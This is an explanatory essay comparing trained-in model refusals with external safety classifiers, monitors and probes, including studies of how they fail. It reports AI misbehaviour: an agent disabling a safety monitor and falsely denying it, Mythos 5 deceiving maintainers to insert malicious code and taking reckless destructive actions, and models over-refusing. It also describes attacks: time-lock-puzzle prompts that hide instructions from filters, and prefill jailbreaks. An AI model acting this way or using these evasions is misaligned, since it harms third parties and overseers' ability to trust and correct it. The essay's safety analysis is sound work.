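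OpenAI also limits how far the model may infer what people really want. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the company's warning that a model which privately decides this "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". The model should point out consequences the user may have overlooked, ask for clarification or offer a safer option, and then leave the decision to the user, within the firm boundaries. It also shouldn't get around a restriction by handing the forbidden part to another system.

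Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI developers closely, thinks the new Spec is much like the old one in substance. It is still a set of principles for action, while Anthropic's constitution puts more weight on character, and he thinks the two documents have moved further apart. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases, where trained-in judgment is supposed to do better than a classifier.

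Anthropic's constitution has a short list of absolute prohibitions, including serious help with weapons capable of mass casualties, and leaves most other decisions to Claude's judgment. For a borderline request, it suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might send the same message and choose the best response for the whole group. Claude should decline some tasks even if only one sender in a million would misuse them, but it can help with others even if most senders have bad intentions, because the possible harm from those tasks is small. A developer weighs much the same factors when setting a classifier's threshold, but Claude can weigh them for each request and also adjust the content of its answer.

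#### Declining openly

Anthropic wants Claude to be open about declining. Claude may turn down all or part of a task without always giving its reasons, but it must not deliberately weaken an answer while implying that it did its best. Even when a company that builds on Claude restricts the topics, Claude should tell users what it can't help with so that they can look elsewhere. By that standard, the hidden intervention that Anthropic launched with Fable 5 would have been dishonest if Claude had chosen it. Claude's constitution governs Claude's conduct and not every system around it, but users would have had good reason to expect the same openness from Anthropic.

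OpenAI asked for something similar in its *Model Spec* (2025), which says that a model that can't carry out an instruction should say so explicitly and then do the rest, or refuse if nothing is left to do. The 2026 edition makes honesty and transparency one of its five values, which includes being truthful about what the model does. OpenAI has also tried to make its reasons for refusing public. Its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a section of an earlier edition meant to cover every reason a model should have for refusing.

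In practice, models often explain their refusals by judging the user. For *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and classified the 3,200 results. The models complied fully or partly 21% of the time. When they refused, most models usually gave an ethical reason, such as that the request was harmful or wrong, instead of citing their own rules. They often offered or provided a safer alternative but did little to soften the refusal itself. In 2% of cases a safety filter blocked the request, which the paper calls "a maximally bare refusal".

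A model that declines in its own words therefore usually gives the user more information to act on than a filter does. But the programmer might find a bare notice easier to accept than a suggestion that maintaining an image library is unethical. A safety classifier had labeled every prompt in the study unsafe, so the study can't show how often models moralize at people with innocent questions.

#### Knowing that other safeguards exist

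Neither company expects the model to prevent all harm by itself. Anthropic tells Claude in the constitution that it is not the only safeguard against misuse, since Anthropic and the companies that build on Claude often have their own. Anthropic reasons that a model that acts as if it were the last line of defense will refuse too much.

OpenAI accepted in its 2025 Spec that model behavior alone can't deal with every risk. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that the Spec covers only the model, while the product also includes monitoring and policy enforcement. OpenAI also notes that a model rarely knows which outside safeguards are in place. This complicates Anthropic's advice, because if Claude gives the programmer the benefit of the doubt expecting a classifier to catch serious misuse, that decision is sound only if a classifier is running.

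### What a weaker filter can't recognize

There is also a mathematical argument for putting judgment inside the model. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some language models, no fast prompt filter can reliably recognize which prompts lead to harm.

Their main theorem assumes a powerful language model that nobody trusts to behave well. It also assumes that the filter's designers can send the model test prompts while they build the filter, but that the filter doesn't have full access to the model's weights once in use. The filter must run much faster than the model and let through nearly all innocent prompts, since a filter that blocked everything would be safe but useless. There must also be many possible innocent prompts, and a cryptographic tool called a time-lock puzzle must exist.

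A time-lock puzzle is quick to make but slow to solve. Ronald Rivest and colleagues proposed one in 1996 that requires squaring a number repeatedly and taking the remainder after each step. As far as anyone knows, extra computers don't help, because each step depends on the result of the one before.

An attacker can lock a harmful instruction inside such a puzzle and hide the puzzle in ordinary text. Programs that generate text make a random choice at each word, and the attacker replaces those random choices with the puzzle's digits. The resulting prompt looks innocent, but a model that knows the method can recover the digits, solve the puzzle and find the instruction.

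If $G$ produces innocent prompts and $G'$ produces these disguised ones, then for every sufficiently fast filter $F$:

$$\Big|\Pr_{x\sim G}[F(x)=\text{pass}]-\Pr_{x\sim G'}[F(x)=\text{pass}]\Big|\le\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is negligible, so a filter that passes 99% of innocent prompts must also pass about 99% of disguised ones. A better threshold can't help, because a fast filter can't distinguish the two groups.

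The result depends heavily on the assumption that the filter is weaker than the model, which Ball and colleagues defend. They argue that if the filter were as capable as the model, a developer could use it in the model's place, and would then have to make sure the filter behaved well too. They also prove versions that hold against much slower filters, but these require the model to cooperate with the attacker by sharing a secret key or publishing a key of its own. Another version covers filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them.

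Supporters of trained-in dispositions take this to mean that a model that solves the puzzle can then read the plain instruction and decline. But the theorem doesn't show that training can produce a model that will decline. It assumes an untrusted model and proves only that such models can exist, not that Claude or GPT is one. Ball and colleagues accept that their model is contrived, but reply that similar weaknesses have turned out to be real before. In 2016, thieves took more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain through a flaw that had once seemed just as artificial.

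The main theorem mostly doesn't apply to output checks. An answer that explains in plain language how to make a nerve agent is easy to recognize however well the attacker disguised the question, and Ball and colleagues note that output filters are trivial to build in such cases. An attacker could ask for the answer in a private code, so Anthropic trained its 2025 input classifier to catch requests to set one up.

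Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem about filtering outputs, which holds even for filters that run longer than the model. It assumes that the harm is hard to judge from the answer itself and that the model produces such answers. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by quietly steering the company away from certain kinds of clients. Another example might be a deliberate weakness hidden in the programmer's patch.

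The argument doesn't apply to probes. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety can't come from filters external to the model's "internals (architecture and weights)", and a probe works from the model's own activations, which may already contain the decoded instruction. The theorem is therefore a good reason to distrust small filters that see only the prompt, but it supports probes about as much as it supports trained-in dispositions.

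### Refusals that are a few words deep

Critics object that training may teach a model to sound like it is refusing without giving it the aim behind the refusal. The best-known evidence comes from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025), which compared safety-trained chatbots with the same models before safety training. Their answers to harmful requests differed mostly in the first few words. When the researchers started the earlier model's answer with a phrase such as "I cannot fulfill", it usually went on to refuse, almost as the safety-trained model would.

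The same shortcut could also make a safety-trained model give harmful content. When the researchers wrote the first few words of a compliant answer, the model often continued it. Supplying five tokens this way worked about 42% of the time against a small version of Meta's Llama 2. The training had apparently taught the model how to begin a refusal but little about what to do once it had begun to comply.

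Qi and colleagues also tried to fix this shallowness by training the model on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, so that it would learn to stop partway. The success rate of the five-token attack fell to about 3%. This shows that the shallowness came from how developers had trained these models, and that better training can reduce it. But the model may only have learned to refuse at more points in the answer, so the result doesn't show that it now understands the danger.

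Later methods address the problem differently. With deliberative alignment, the model reasons about the policy before it starts its answer. With safe-completions, the grader scores the whole answer, so a polite opening doesn't raise the score if dangerous instructions follow. *ALTSTEER* (2026) reviews a growing body of work that trains models to give explanations and safer alternatives. It proposes using steering to improve what a model writes when it refuses, without changing its decision to refuse.

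None of this shows whether a model has learned the aim. OpenAI had trained o3 to reason about its policies, but o3 still answered one version of the fireworks question and refused the other. Safe-completions also depend on their graders, and a model can learn which faults the graders miss. *Don't Walk the Line* (Ball and Haupt, 2026) describes this problem in models trained to avoid a safety filter. The training often pushes answers toward the filter's threshold, where the filter makes most of its mistakes.

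Models can also defer to rules too readily. Li and colleagues cite 2026 work by Pattison and others on "blind refusal", in which models refuse to help people get around a rule whether it is just, unjust or absurd. A model that understood why rules deserve respect would treat those cases differently.

OpenAI concedes much of this. In its March 2026 account of the Spec, it writes that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. It adds that deliberative alignment helps but is "not a complete solution". OpenAI has published tests of how closely its models follow the Spec, and with the October revision it acknowledged that they don't yet follow it fully. Constantin reports that OpenAI had revealed a troubling case a week before that revision, in which an agent it was running took out a safety monitor and afterwards falsely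 denied it.

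## The case for combining the two

Most large developers use trained-in refusals and separate classifiers together, because neither is reliable enough alone. Engineers call this defense in depth, and OpenAI lists it as a core principle of its safety work, according to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025). The main appeal is that several weak safeguards can together be more reliable than one strong one. A single safeguard that fails 1% of the time lets through one harmful request in a hundred, while ten that each fail 10% of the time would let through only one in ten billion if their failures were independent.

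The calculation depends on that proviso, which is easy to assume but takes some work to check. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

### What a second layer is worth

For a model with one classifier, the share of harmful requests that get through is:

$$P(\text{gets through}) = P(\text{model answers}) \times P(\text{classifier misses} \mid \text{model answers})$$

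The vertical bar means "given that", so the last term is the classifier's miss rate on the requests the model would answer. The result is the same whichever layer acts first.

Suppose a model answers 10% of harmful requests. If the classifier misses 10% of those, 1% of all harmful requests get through, and if it misses 60%, 6% get through.

A developer can't work out from a classifier's overall miss rate how many harmful answers it would stop when combined with the model's own refusals. Suppose a model refuses 900 of 1,000 harmful requests and answers the other 100. A classifier that misses 100 of the 1,000 might miss 10 of the answered requests and 90 of the refused ones, or 60 and 40. The miss rate is 10% in both cases, but six times as many harmful answers get through in the second. In the worst case, the classifier misses all 100 requests that the model answers, so adding it stops none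 of the harmful answers.

Adding a classifier to an unchanged model can't increase the number of harmful requests that get answered. But the classifier also blocks some harmless requests that the model would have answered, so it is only worth adding if it also blocks harmful requests that the model would have answered.

Engineers have met this problem in multi-version programming, where separate teams write the same program in the hope that they will make different mistakes. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites work by Knight and Leveson that measured how far the teams' mistakes overlapped. They overlap because some problems are harder than others, and everyone tends to get those wrong.

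AI safeguards seem to behave similarly. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) measured seven safeguards layered around a language model and found that they did not fail independently. Some harmful tasks were harder to defend against than others, and these differences accounted for 71% to 83% of the association between pairs of safeguards, depending on the statistical method. The study could not attribute the dependence to the kinds of safeguard in each pair, so choosing two very different designs may help less than expected.

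### What classifiers catch when the model would answer

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) provides the most direct test of overlap between a model's refusals and the classifiers around it. Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public collections and used a language model to write indirect, direct and blunt versions of each, all asking for the same thing. For a plan to steal from an elderly woman, the indirect version asks how a character in a story might quietly take advantage of a neighbor, and the blunt one asks for a foolproof way to rob her. Two other models checked that the meaning had not changed, and human annotators confirmed this for a sample.

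Karne then gave each version to Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open model from Google, eight times. A request counted as answered if Gemma complied at least once. Gemma answered 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. It refused 344 requests when they were blunt but answered them in a softer wording.

Karne had two automated graders compare the answers with the original requests, because softer wording can make a request milder, and a model is right to answer a milder request. For 297 of the 344 original requests, both graders found at least one harmful answer.

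Next, Karne ran the same requests through four guard models that read only the prompt, and through three monitors that read Gemma's activations. Karne set every threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless WildChat prompts. On the indirect versions, all seven did worse on the requests that Gemma answered:

| Monitor | Flagged, of requests Gemma refused | Flagged, of requests Gemma answered | Missed, of the 344 |
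|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 153 |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 261 |

Llama Guard 3 flagged about 5% of the answered requests from StrongREJECT, the largest of the three collections, and 2% of those from HarmBench. But it flagged 94% of the blunt versions, so a developer who tested it only on plainly worded harmful requests would think it was excellent.

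Gemma and Llama Guard 3 often failed on the same prompts. Of the 1,941 prompts across the three wordings, Gemma answered 423 and Llama Guard 3 missed about 38%. About 380 harmful prompts passed both, compared with the roughly 160 expected if the two had failed independently.

#### Why the same requests get past both

Karne's explanation is that the model and the monitors all treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. Gemma's activations contain a signal that rises when a request seems harmful. This signal was 1.2 to 1.5 standard deviations above the level for harmless prompts on the requests that Gemma answered, and 3.1 to 4.9 above it on those that Gemma refused. A probe that relies on this signal will tend to miss requests that the model fails to recognize as harmful. Reading the model's activations is therefore a weakness here, although it helps against disguised text that the model has to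 decode.

Karne also changed Qwen3Guard's activations to represent requests as blunter without changing their text. Karne calculated the average difference in activations between indirect and blunt versions of some requests, then added it to the guard's activations for other requests. The share that Qwen3Guard flagged rose from 26% to 100%, while a random change of the same size had almost no effect. A change calculated from harmless requests alone raised the share to 96%. Karne tried this on only one guard, but the result is strong evidence that this guard's verdict depended on tone as well as content.

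Adding more monitors hardly helped. In 15 of the 21 possible pairs, both monitors missed the same requests more often than expected by chance. The best pair cut the number of missed requests from 153 to 108, but it also flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts. With its threshold lowered to flag the same share of harmless prompts, gpt-oss-safeguard alone would have missed 116, eight more than the pair.

These results apply more to guard models that any developer can download than to the classifiers around Fable 5. The text guards checked only the request, whereas an exchange classifier also checks the answer, which may be plainly dangerous even when the request is not. The requests were single messages in English about general harms, and Karne left out the most sensitive categories because the rewriting model refused to rewrite them. A request counted as answered if one of eight attempts succeeded,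 which fits a persistent user better than someone who asks once. A second model, Qwen3-32B, showed much the same gap, though for gpt-oss-safeguard it disappeared on indirect requests.

#### What retraining changed

Karne closed most of the gap by retraining Qwen3Guard on 450 of the harmful requests. Karne tested the retrained classifier on the other 197, of which Gemma had answered 105 when they were phrased indirectly.

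| What Karne added to Qwen3Guard's training | Flagged, of 105 requests Gemma answered | Flagged, of harmless indirect prompts | Flagged, of harmless XSTest prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| Harmful requests in all three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% |
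| The same, plus harmless requests with alarming words and a penalty for changing earlier scores on harmless text | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% |

Training the guard only on harmful indirect requests made it treat indirect wording as a sign of harm, so it flagged 16% of harmless questions that were polite and roundabout. Adding harmless examples in the same three wordings to the training data removed most of these false positives. The guard still flagged too many harmless XSTest prompts, such as a question about killing a computer process. The last version in the table halved the false positives on XSTest but caught fewer harmful requests that used persuasion.

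A more obvious fix failed. Karne added 1,350 safe prompts from OR-Bench that resemble harmful ones, expecting to reduce false positives, but the guard learned that indirect requests near a harmful topic are usually safe. On 24 collections of harmful prompts not used in its training, its catch rate fell from 55% to 44%, the same as before any retraining.

Retraining can therefore make a classifier catch much more of what the model misses, though it makes things somewhat worse for innocent users. Developers can apply this by collecting the harmful requests that their own model answers and training the classifier on those, along with harmless requests in the same style.

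### Training the model for its filter

A developer can also train the model so that the classifier makes fewer mistakes. Ball and Haupt propose boundary guidance, which rewards the model for answers that score far from the classifier's threshold in either direction, to keep answers from bunching near it.

They first show why the threshold is the worst place to be. As the score rises, showing an answer to the user becomes less worthwhile and blocking it becomes more worthwhile. A well-chosen threshold is the point where the two are equally good, so the system gains if answers move away from that point. Their reward for an answer is:

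$$R = u + |t - 0.5|$$

Here $u$ measures how helpful the answer is, $t$ is the classifier's score for how likely it is to be unsafe, and 0.5 is the threshold. An answer that scores 0.45 gets a bonus of 0.05, while one that scores 0.02 gets 0.48. An unsafe answer that scores 0.98 also gets 0.48, because the classifier can easily catch it.

Ball and Haupt fine-tuned four open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using Llama Guard 2 as the classifier. The training set had 7,880 prompts: 4,000 jailbreaks, 3,000 ordinary instructions and 880 harmful questions. GPT-4.1 then scored the whole system's output. A blocked answer got the best score for harmlessness and the worst for helpfulness.

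The harm score fell for all four models, including from 0.19 to 0.04 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 0.14 to 0.03 for the largest. Changes in helpfulness were small, ranging from a rise of 0.13 for the smallest model to a statistically insignificant fall of 0.05 for the largest. As intended, the training also pushed the classifier's scores toward the extremes. On jailbreak prompts, the share of the smallest model's answers that scored below 0.1 or above 0.9 rose from 80% to 97%.

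The main comparison is with the same models before fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how much better boundary guidance is than ordinary training to avoid a filter. The method also needs a good classifier. When Ball and Haupt dropped the helpfulness reward and used a 2-billion-parameter classifier, the 7-billion-parameter model's helpfulness score fell from 2.99 to 2.10. The smallest model, trained without the helpfulness reward, learned to refuse nearly everything.

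A more serious limit is that distance from the threshold helps only if the classifier's confident scores are usually right. Karne's study gives reason to doubt this, since Llama Guard 3 passed indirect harmful requests even when Karne made its threshold far stricter. Ball and Haupt acknowledge that boundary guidance could teach a model to produce more of whatever its classifier confidently gets wrong. They also leave open what happens when a developer trains the model with one classifier and later switches to another. This matters because easy replacement is one of the main attractions of a separate classifier.

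### One model with and without classifiers

Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released in June 2026, allow a cleaner comparison than most experiments because they have the same weights. Any difference in how they handle the same requests must come from the safeguards around them.

According to Anthropic's system card, Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5 on tasks where the classifiers don't trigger, and about as well as Opus 4.8 on tasks where they do, including cybersecurity work. Adding the classifiers removed much of the model's most dangerous ability from general use without retraining the model.

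The formula is incomplete because when a classifier flags a harmful request, the request falls back to Opus, which may still answer it. A full count would add Opus's harmful answers to those Fable 5 gives when its classifiers miss a request.

The classifiers don't change how the model behaves on topics they don't cover. According to the system card, the model sometimes responded worse than earlier models did in conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely dealt with this by changing the standing instructions in its own app, and it planned to improve the training of later models.

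Anthropic also found that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Its study of the model's internals indicated that the model recognizes these actions as transgressions as it takes them. Fable 5 presumably has the same tendency. A classifier for dangerous topics would do little to stop an agent from deleting the wrong files during ordinary office work.

### Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards

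In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gave seven models a hacking exercise on a simulated network. To measure their full abilities, it switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and left the models connected to the internet. With the classifiers off, the test showed what training could and couldn't prevent by itself.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 10 runs, out of 122, in which a model acted against real people or organizations that had no part in the exercise. Nine of the 10 were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious one, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and deceived people to win approval for it. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

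In their October report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether Mythos 5 had mistaken real people for part of the exercise. They resumed the run in a simulation from just before the attack and edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information that pointed to a real maintainer on the real internet. With about four of these, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. It still attacked in every run when given all 16. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

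The model could therefore state the right judgment and act against it. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they lacked the information about its training needed to test this. Several other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, showed the same inconsistency to a lesser extent. Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack in the replays, though it more often suspected it was being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or such suspicion explains why newer models behaved better.

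This is good evidence against relying on training alone, but it doesn't show that classifiers would have prevented the incident, because AISI kept them off in the replays too. Classifiers would probably have interrupted the exercise at some point, since the assigned task was itself hacking. But on ExploitBench, Fable 5's safeguards took 27 turns on average to flag a run, and an agent can do a lot in that time. AISI also had no monitoring designed to watch the runs as they happened, and in some runs an error in the instructions made the task look impossible without going beyond its limits.

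The incident again raises the problem of overlap. After a separate incident involving Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that one of its monitors would probably not have flagged the model's behavior, because the model had reasoned its way to a false justification. If a monitor accepts the model's account of what it is doing, an error in that account can defeat both the monitor and the model's trained-in refusals.

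### Whether one layer leads to neglect of the other

A developer who trusts either the classifiers or the model's training may put less effort into other safeguards. AISI's account of the July test gives an example involving training. The institute had not told the agents to avoid attacking outsiders, partly because such instructions had not seemed clearly necessary for models with alignment training. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and was slow to reconsider as models became more capable.

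There is less evidence for neglect in the other direction, but one of Ball and Haupt's experiments shows how it could happen. They rewarded the model for answering unsafe prompts in a more obviously unsafe way, expecting the filter to catch the result. The model refused less often, and the filter didn't catch everything. The harm score for the largest model nearly doubled, from 0.14 to 0.27, and helpfulness fell as well.

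The companies' public position is that they must improve both. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected, and also examines why Mythos 5 behaved as it did. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also treats the summer's incidents as both a security and a training problem. But a company may still stop paying for a second layer when the first seems to be working, particularly if it is in a hurry to release a model.

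Testing would make it easier to detect when a developer has neglected one of the layers. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* recommends testing the assembled system, because separate scores can't show how the layers' failures overlap. But a developer also needs to test each layer with the other switched off. A system that lets through 1% of harmful requests might combine a model that answers 10% of them with a classifier that misses 10% of those, or a model that answers all of them with a classifier that misses 1%. Both systems would get the same score when tested as a whole, but the second model would answer every harmful request if the developer lifted the classifier for a vetted customer or somebody stole the weights.

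## Whether users can tell what stopped them

When a separate classifier blocks a request, the system can record which classifier acted, at what point, and which model answered instead. Supporters of classifiers argue that developers can therefore tell users exactly what blocked the request. Supporters of trained-in refusals reply that such a notice only labels the block, while a model that declines can explain why.

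Neither claim has fully held up in real products. Developers have sometimes chosen not to announce what their classifiers did. A model's stated reason for refusing is also just generated text, and it may not match the actual cause. When OpenAI's o3 refused one version of the fireworks question, the user could not tell from its one-line apology that the wording had caused the refusal.

### Fable 5's hidden limit

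When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it announced that users would see a notice whenever the classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model stopped a request. If someone asked for help building a frontier language model, however, Fable 5 would still answer, but less well, and the user would not find out.

The next day, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison quoted the original wording in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026). Under that wording, the limit covered work such as building the software that feeds text to a model in training, running that training across many machines, and designing AI chips. Anthropic listed three methods it could use to weaken the answers: changing the prompt before the model received it, steering the model's activations, and light fine-tuning, which changes only a small number of weights.

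Anthropic's reason was that Fable 5 might speed up other developers who were building equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. Anthropic's terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but it expected the developers it worried about most to ignore the terms.

Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. The share could be much higher for the people doing this work. If all the affected requests came from 0.1% of organizations, and those organizations sent an average number of requests, about 30% of their requests would get a weakened answer (0.03 ÷ 0.1). If they sent ten times the average, the share would be 3%.

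Suppose a university engineer asks why a training run keeps stalling when it is spread over 64 chips, and Fable 5 suggests three plausible fixes that don't work. The engineer can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge, the question left out something important, or the limit took effect. If the limit is hidden, the engineer will probably spend another week trying bad fixes, whereas a visible block would at least let them try another model or report a mistake.

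The policy was public but easy to miss. Anthropic described it in a 319-page system card, while the developer guide that Bricken and colleagues published on launch day listed only the three visible kinds of block. The system card also specified that Fable 5 would not switch models. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* incorrectly reported that researchers had noticed Fable 5 quietly sending requests to a lesser model, and that the documentation didn't mention the restriction. Anthropic did hide each use of the limit, so the engineer couldn't tell when it had been applied.

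#### What the critics objected to

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that complaints began within hours, both from open-source researchers, who often criticize Anthropic, and from AI safety experts, who usually side with it. Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it added credibility to the argument that AI safety is hype to justify monopolies.

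Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, objected mainly to the secrecy. In *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, an essay in his newsletter Interconnects, he accepted that Anthropic had the right to use the visible cybersecurity and biology classifiers, even though they seemed oversensitive. He could not accept a model that becomes less intelligent without his being told, and called it "categorically misaligned". He also thought that treating AI research differently made Anthropic's motives look commercial, and he asked why the company hadn't used a classifier there too.

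Other critics would also have objected to a limit that users were told about. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, complained that Anthropic would use its best model for frontier research while hampering everyone else who tried to do the same, and so increase its lead. Behnam Neyshabur, who once co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, worried about people who develop AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Even with a notice, those researchers would lack access to the model's full ability.

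#### The reversal

Anthropic backed down within about two days. It apologized, told reporters that it had "made the wrong tradeoff", and revised the system card on June 11. Requests flagged by the limit would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, as cybersecurity and biology requests already did, and programmers would receive a reason.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation of why it hid the limit. People can probe a visible safeguard because they can see whether each new wording gets through, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. Anthropic could aim a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release it sooner, with very few false positives. When it gave up the hidden version, it warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the new classifiers.

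The explanation is coherent, and a narrow hidden limit may well have caught fewer innocent requests than the visible one that replaced it. But users had to trust Anthropic about how narrow it was. People it wrongly affected couldn't report the mistake, so Anthropic would have lost one of the main ways developers learn about false positives. Anyone who used Fable 5 for machine learning also had a reason to wonder about every disappointing answer, including the great majority that the limit didn't affect.

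The change addressed the objection to secrecy but not the others. Willison welcomed it but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category. Lambert added a note to his essay crediting the company for acting quickly, and wrote that the change did not fully repair the broken trust.

#### The model's own objections

Anthropic had also asked the model about the hidden limit. The Mythos 5 system card reports that early prototypes of the safeguard caused the model to fail repeatedly at reasoning and show apparent distress. Anthropic then tracked signs of distress in the model's behavior and with probes on its activations, and found no increase in the released version compared with the model without the safeguard.

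Anthropic also gave Claude models internal documents about the safeguards and interviewed them. Anthropic doesn't list the concerns Mythos 5 raised, but writes that it had resolved the central ones by launch. *Fable and Mythos Model Welfare*, a commentary on the system card, adds that the model was concerned about how being changed while running might affect its welfare, and that it asked Anthropic to extend its welfare assessments to such changes. Mythos 5 prefers the visible fallback to the original design, though it still has some concerns about the fallback.

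Mythos 5 is unusually skeptical of its self-reports, so its preferences are weak evidence that the limit wronged it. The prototype failures matter even if a model has no welfare to protect, because they indicate that altering a model while it runs can make it less helpful and its reasoning erratic. Users would have little reason to check the answer more carefully unless they knew about the change.

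### What users and programmers see now

In Anthropic's own apps, the limit on frontier-model work now looks the same to users as the other limits. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says that the user gets a notice of the switch and that a label on the answer shows which model wrote it. The conversation stays on Opus until the user changes it back. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5.5 has a similar limit and falls back to Opus 5, with a notice each time. That page also says that the classifiers block attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning instead of switching models.

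Programmers who reach the model through the API get more detail. A blocked request comes back with the stop reason "refusal" and usually a category and a short explanation. The categories cover cybersecurity, biology, frontier-model development, extraction of the model's reasoning, and other harms. Anthropic warns in its documentation that harmless machine-learning work can trigger the frontier-model category, so an engineer who gets that label knows it isn't an accusation. When a block fits no named category, both the category and the explanation are empty.

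If the programmer has set up a fallback, the response also contains a marker naming the model that declined and the one that took over. But after a fallback, the API can send later requests in the same conversation straight to the weaker model for about an hour. No model has declined those requests, so there is no marker, and the programmer has to check the usage record to find out which model answered. Bricken and colleagues wrote that at launch, if a classifier blocked a streamed request before any text had appeared, Opus began the answer without an event marking the switch. The current version puts a marker at the start.

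| Where the user works | What shows that a classifier acted | What can remain unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own apps | A notice, and a label naming the model that answered | Which message or file triggered it |
| API without fallback | A stop reason, usually with a category and explanation | The cause, when the category is empty |
| API with fallback | A marker naming both models and the category | Which model wrote later answers, unless the programmer checks the usage record |
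| Cursor, a code editor, as its forum described it | Opus 4.8 in the billing breakdown | Which replies came from Opus |

The last row comes from *Is there any indication within Cursor when Fable 5 falls back*, a thread by a user who suspected that some replies were coming from Opus. The reply on Cursor's behalf confirmed that the editor had no indicator and kept showing the request as Fable 5. It also described the switch as Anthropic's decision, but according to Anthropic's documentation, API customers get no fallback unless they configure one, so Cursor had presumably turned it on. The editor didn't show users the information Anthropic had supplied about the switch.

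A missing notice can affect a lot of work. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line coding tasks, 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts hit a block and finished on Opus 4.8, compared with the under 5% of sessions that Anthropic reported for general use. Someone doing similar work in an editor that doesn't show the switch would regularly judge Fable 5 by what Opus had written.

Even a prompt and accurate notice leaves out most of what the programmer with the image library would want to know. The programmer can learn from it that a cybersecurity classifier acted, but not that an old bug report in the same folder raised the score above the threshold. Anthropic is also beginning to use what it calls "account trust signals" in the safeguards for Opus 5 and 5.5. Two people might then send the same question and get different results, and a notice that gives only the category wouldn't explain why.

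When users can't tell what stopped them, they come up with theories. Several people quoted in *Fable and Mythos Model Welfare* found that classifiers interrupted conversations about Fable's own situation. Some concluded that the trigger was real anger inside the model rather than acted anger, and one tried to test this by making the model angry. They may be right that the classifiers respond to something besides the words, since the cybersecurity safeguard uses a probe on the model's activations. But these were informal experiments over three days, and one of the experimenters thought Anthropic had almost certainly not intended the effect.

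### OpenAI's unannounced switches

OpenAI had a similar dispute in September 2025, over conversations about feelings. On September 2 it published *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), which described a plan to send a reasoning model some sensitive conversations, such as those in which the system detects "signs of acute distress". OpenAI planned this because, it said, reasoning models apply its safety guidelines more consistently. In the post, OpenAI said the switch would happen whichever model the user had chosen, but did not promise to notify users when it happened.

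On September 27, users found the switch in the technical data that ChatGPT sends with each answer. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (Lex, 2025), a pseudonymous user's study of 48 exchanges, shows that this data included a record that an automatic switcher was on and the name of the model that had replied, "gpt-5-chat-safety", which OpenAI had not documented.

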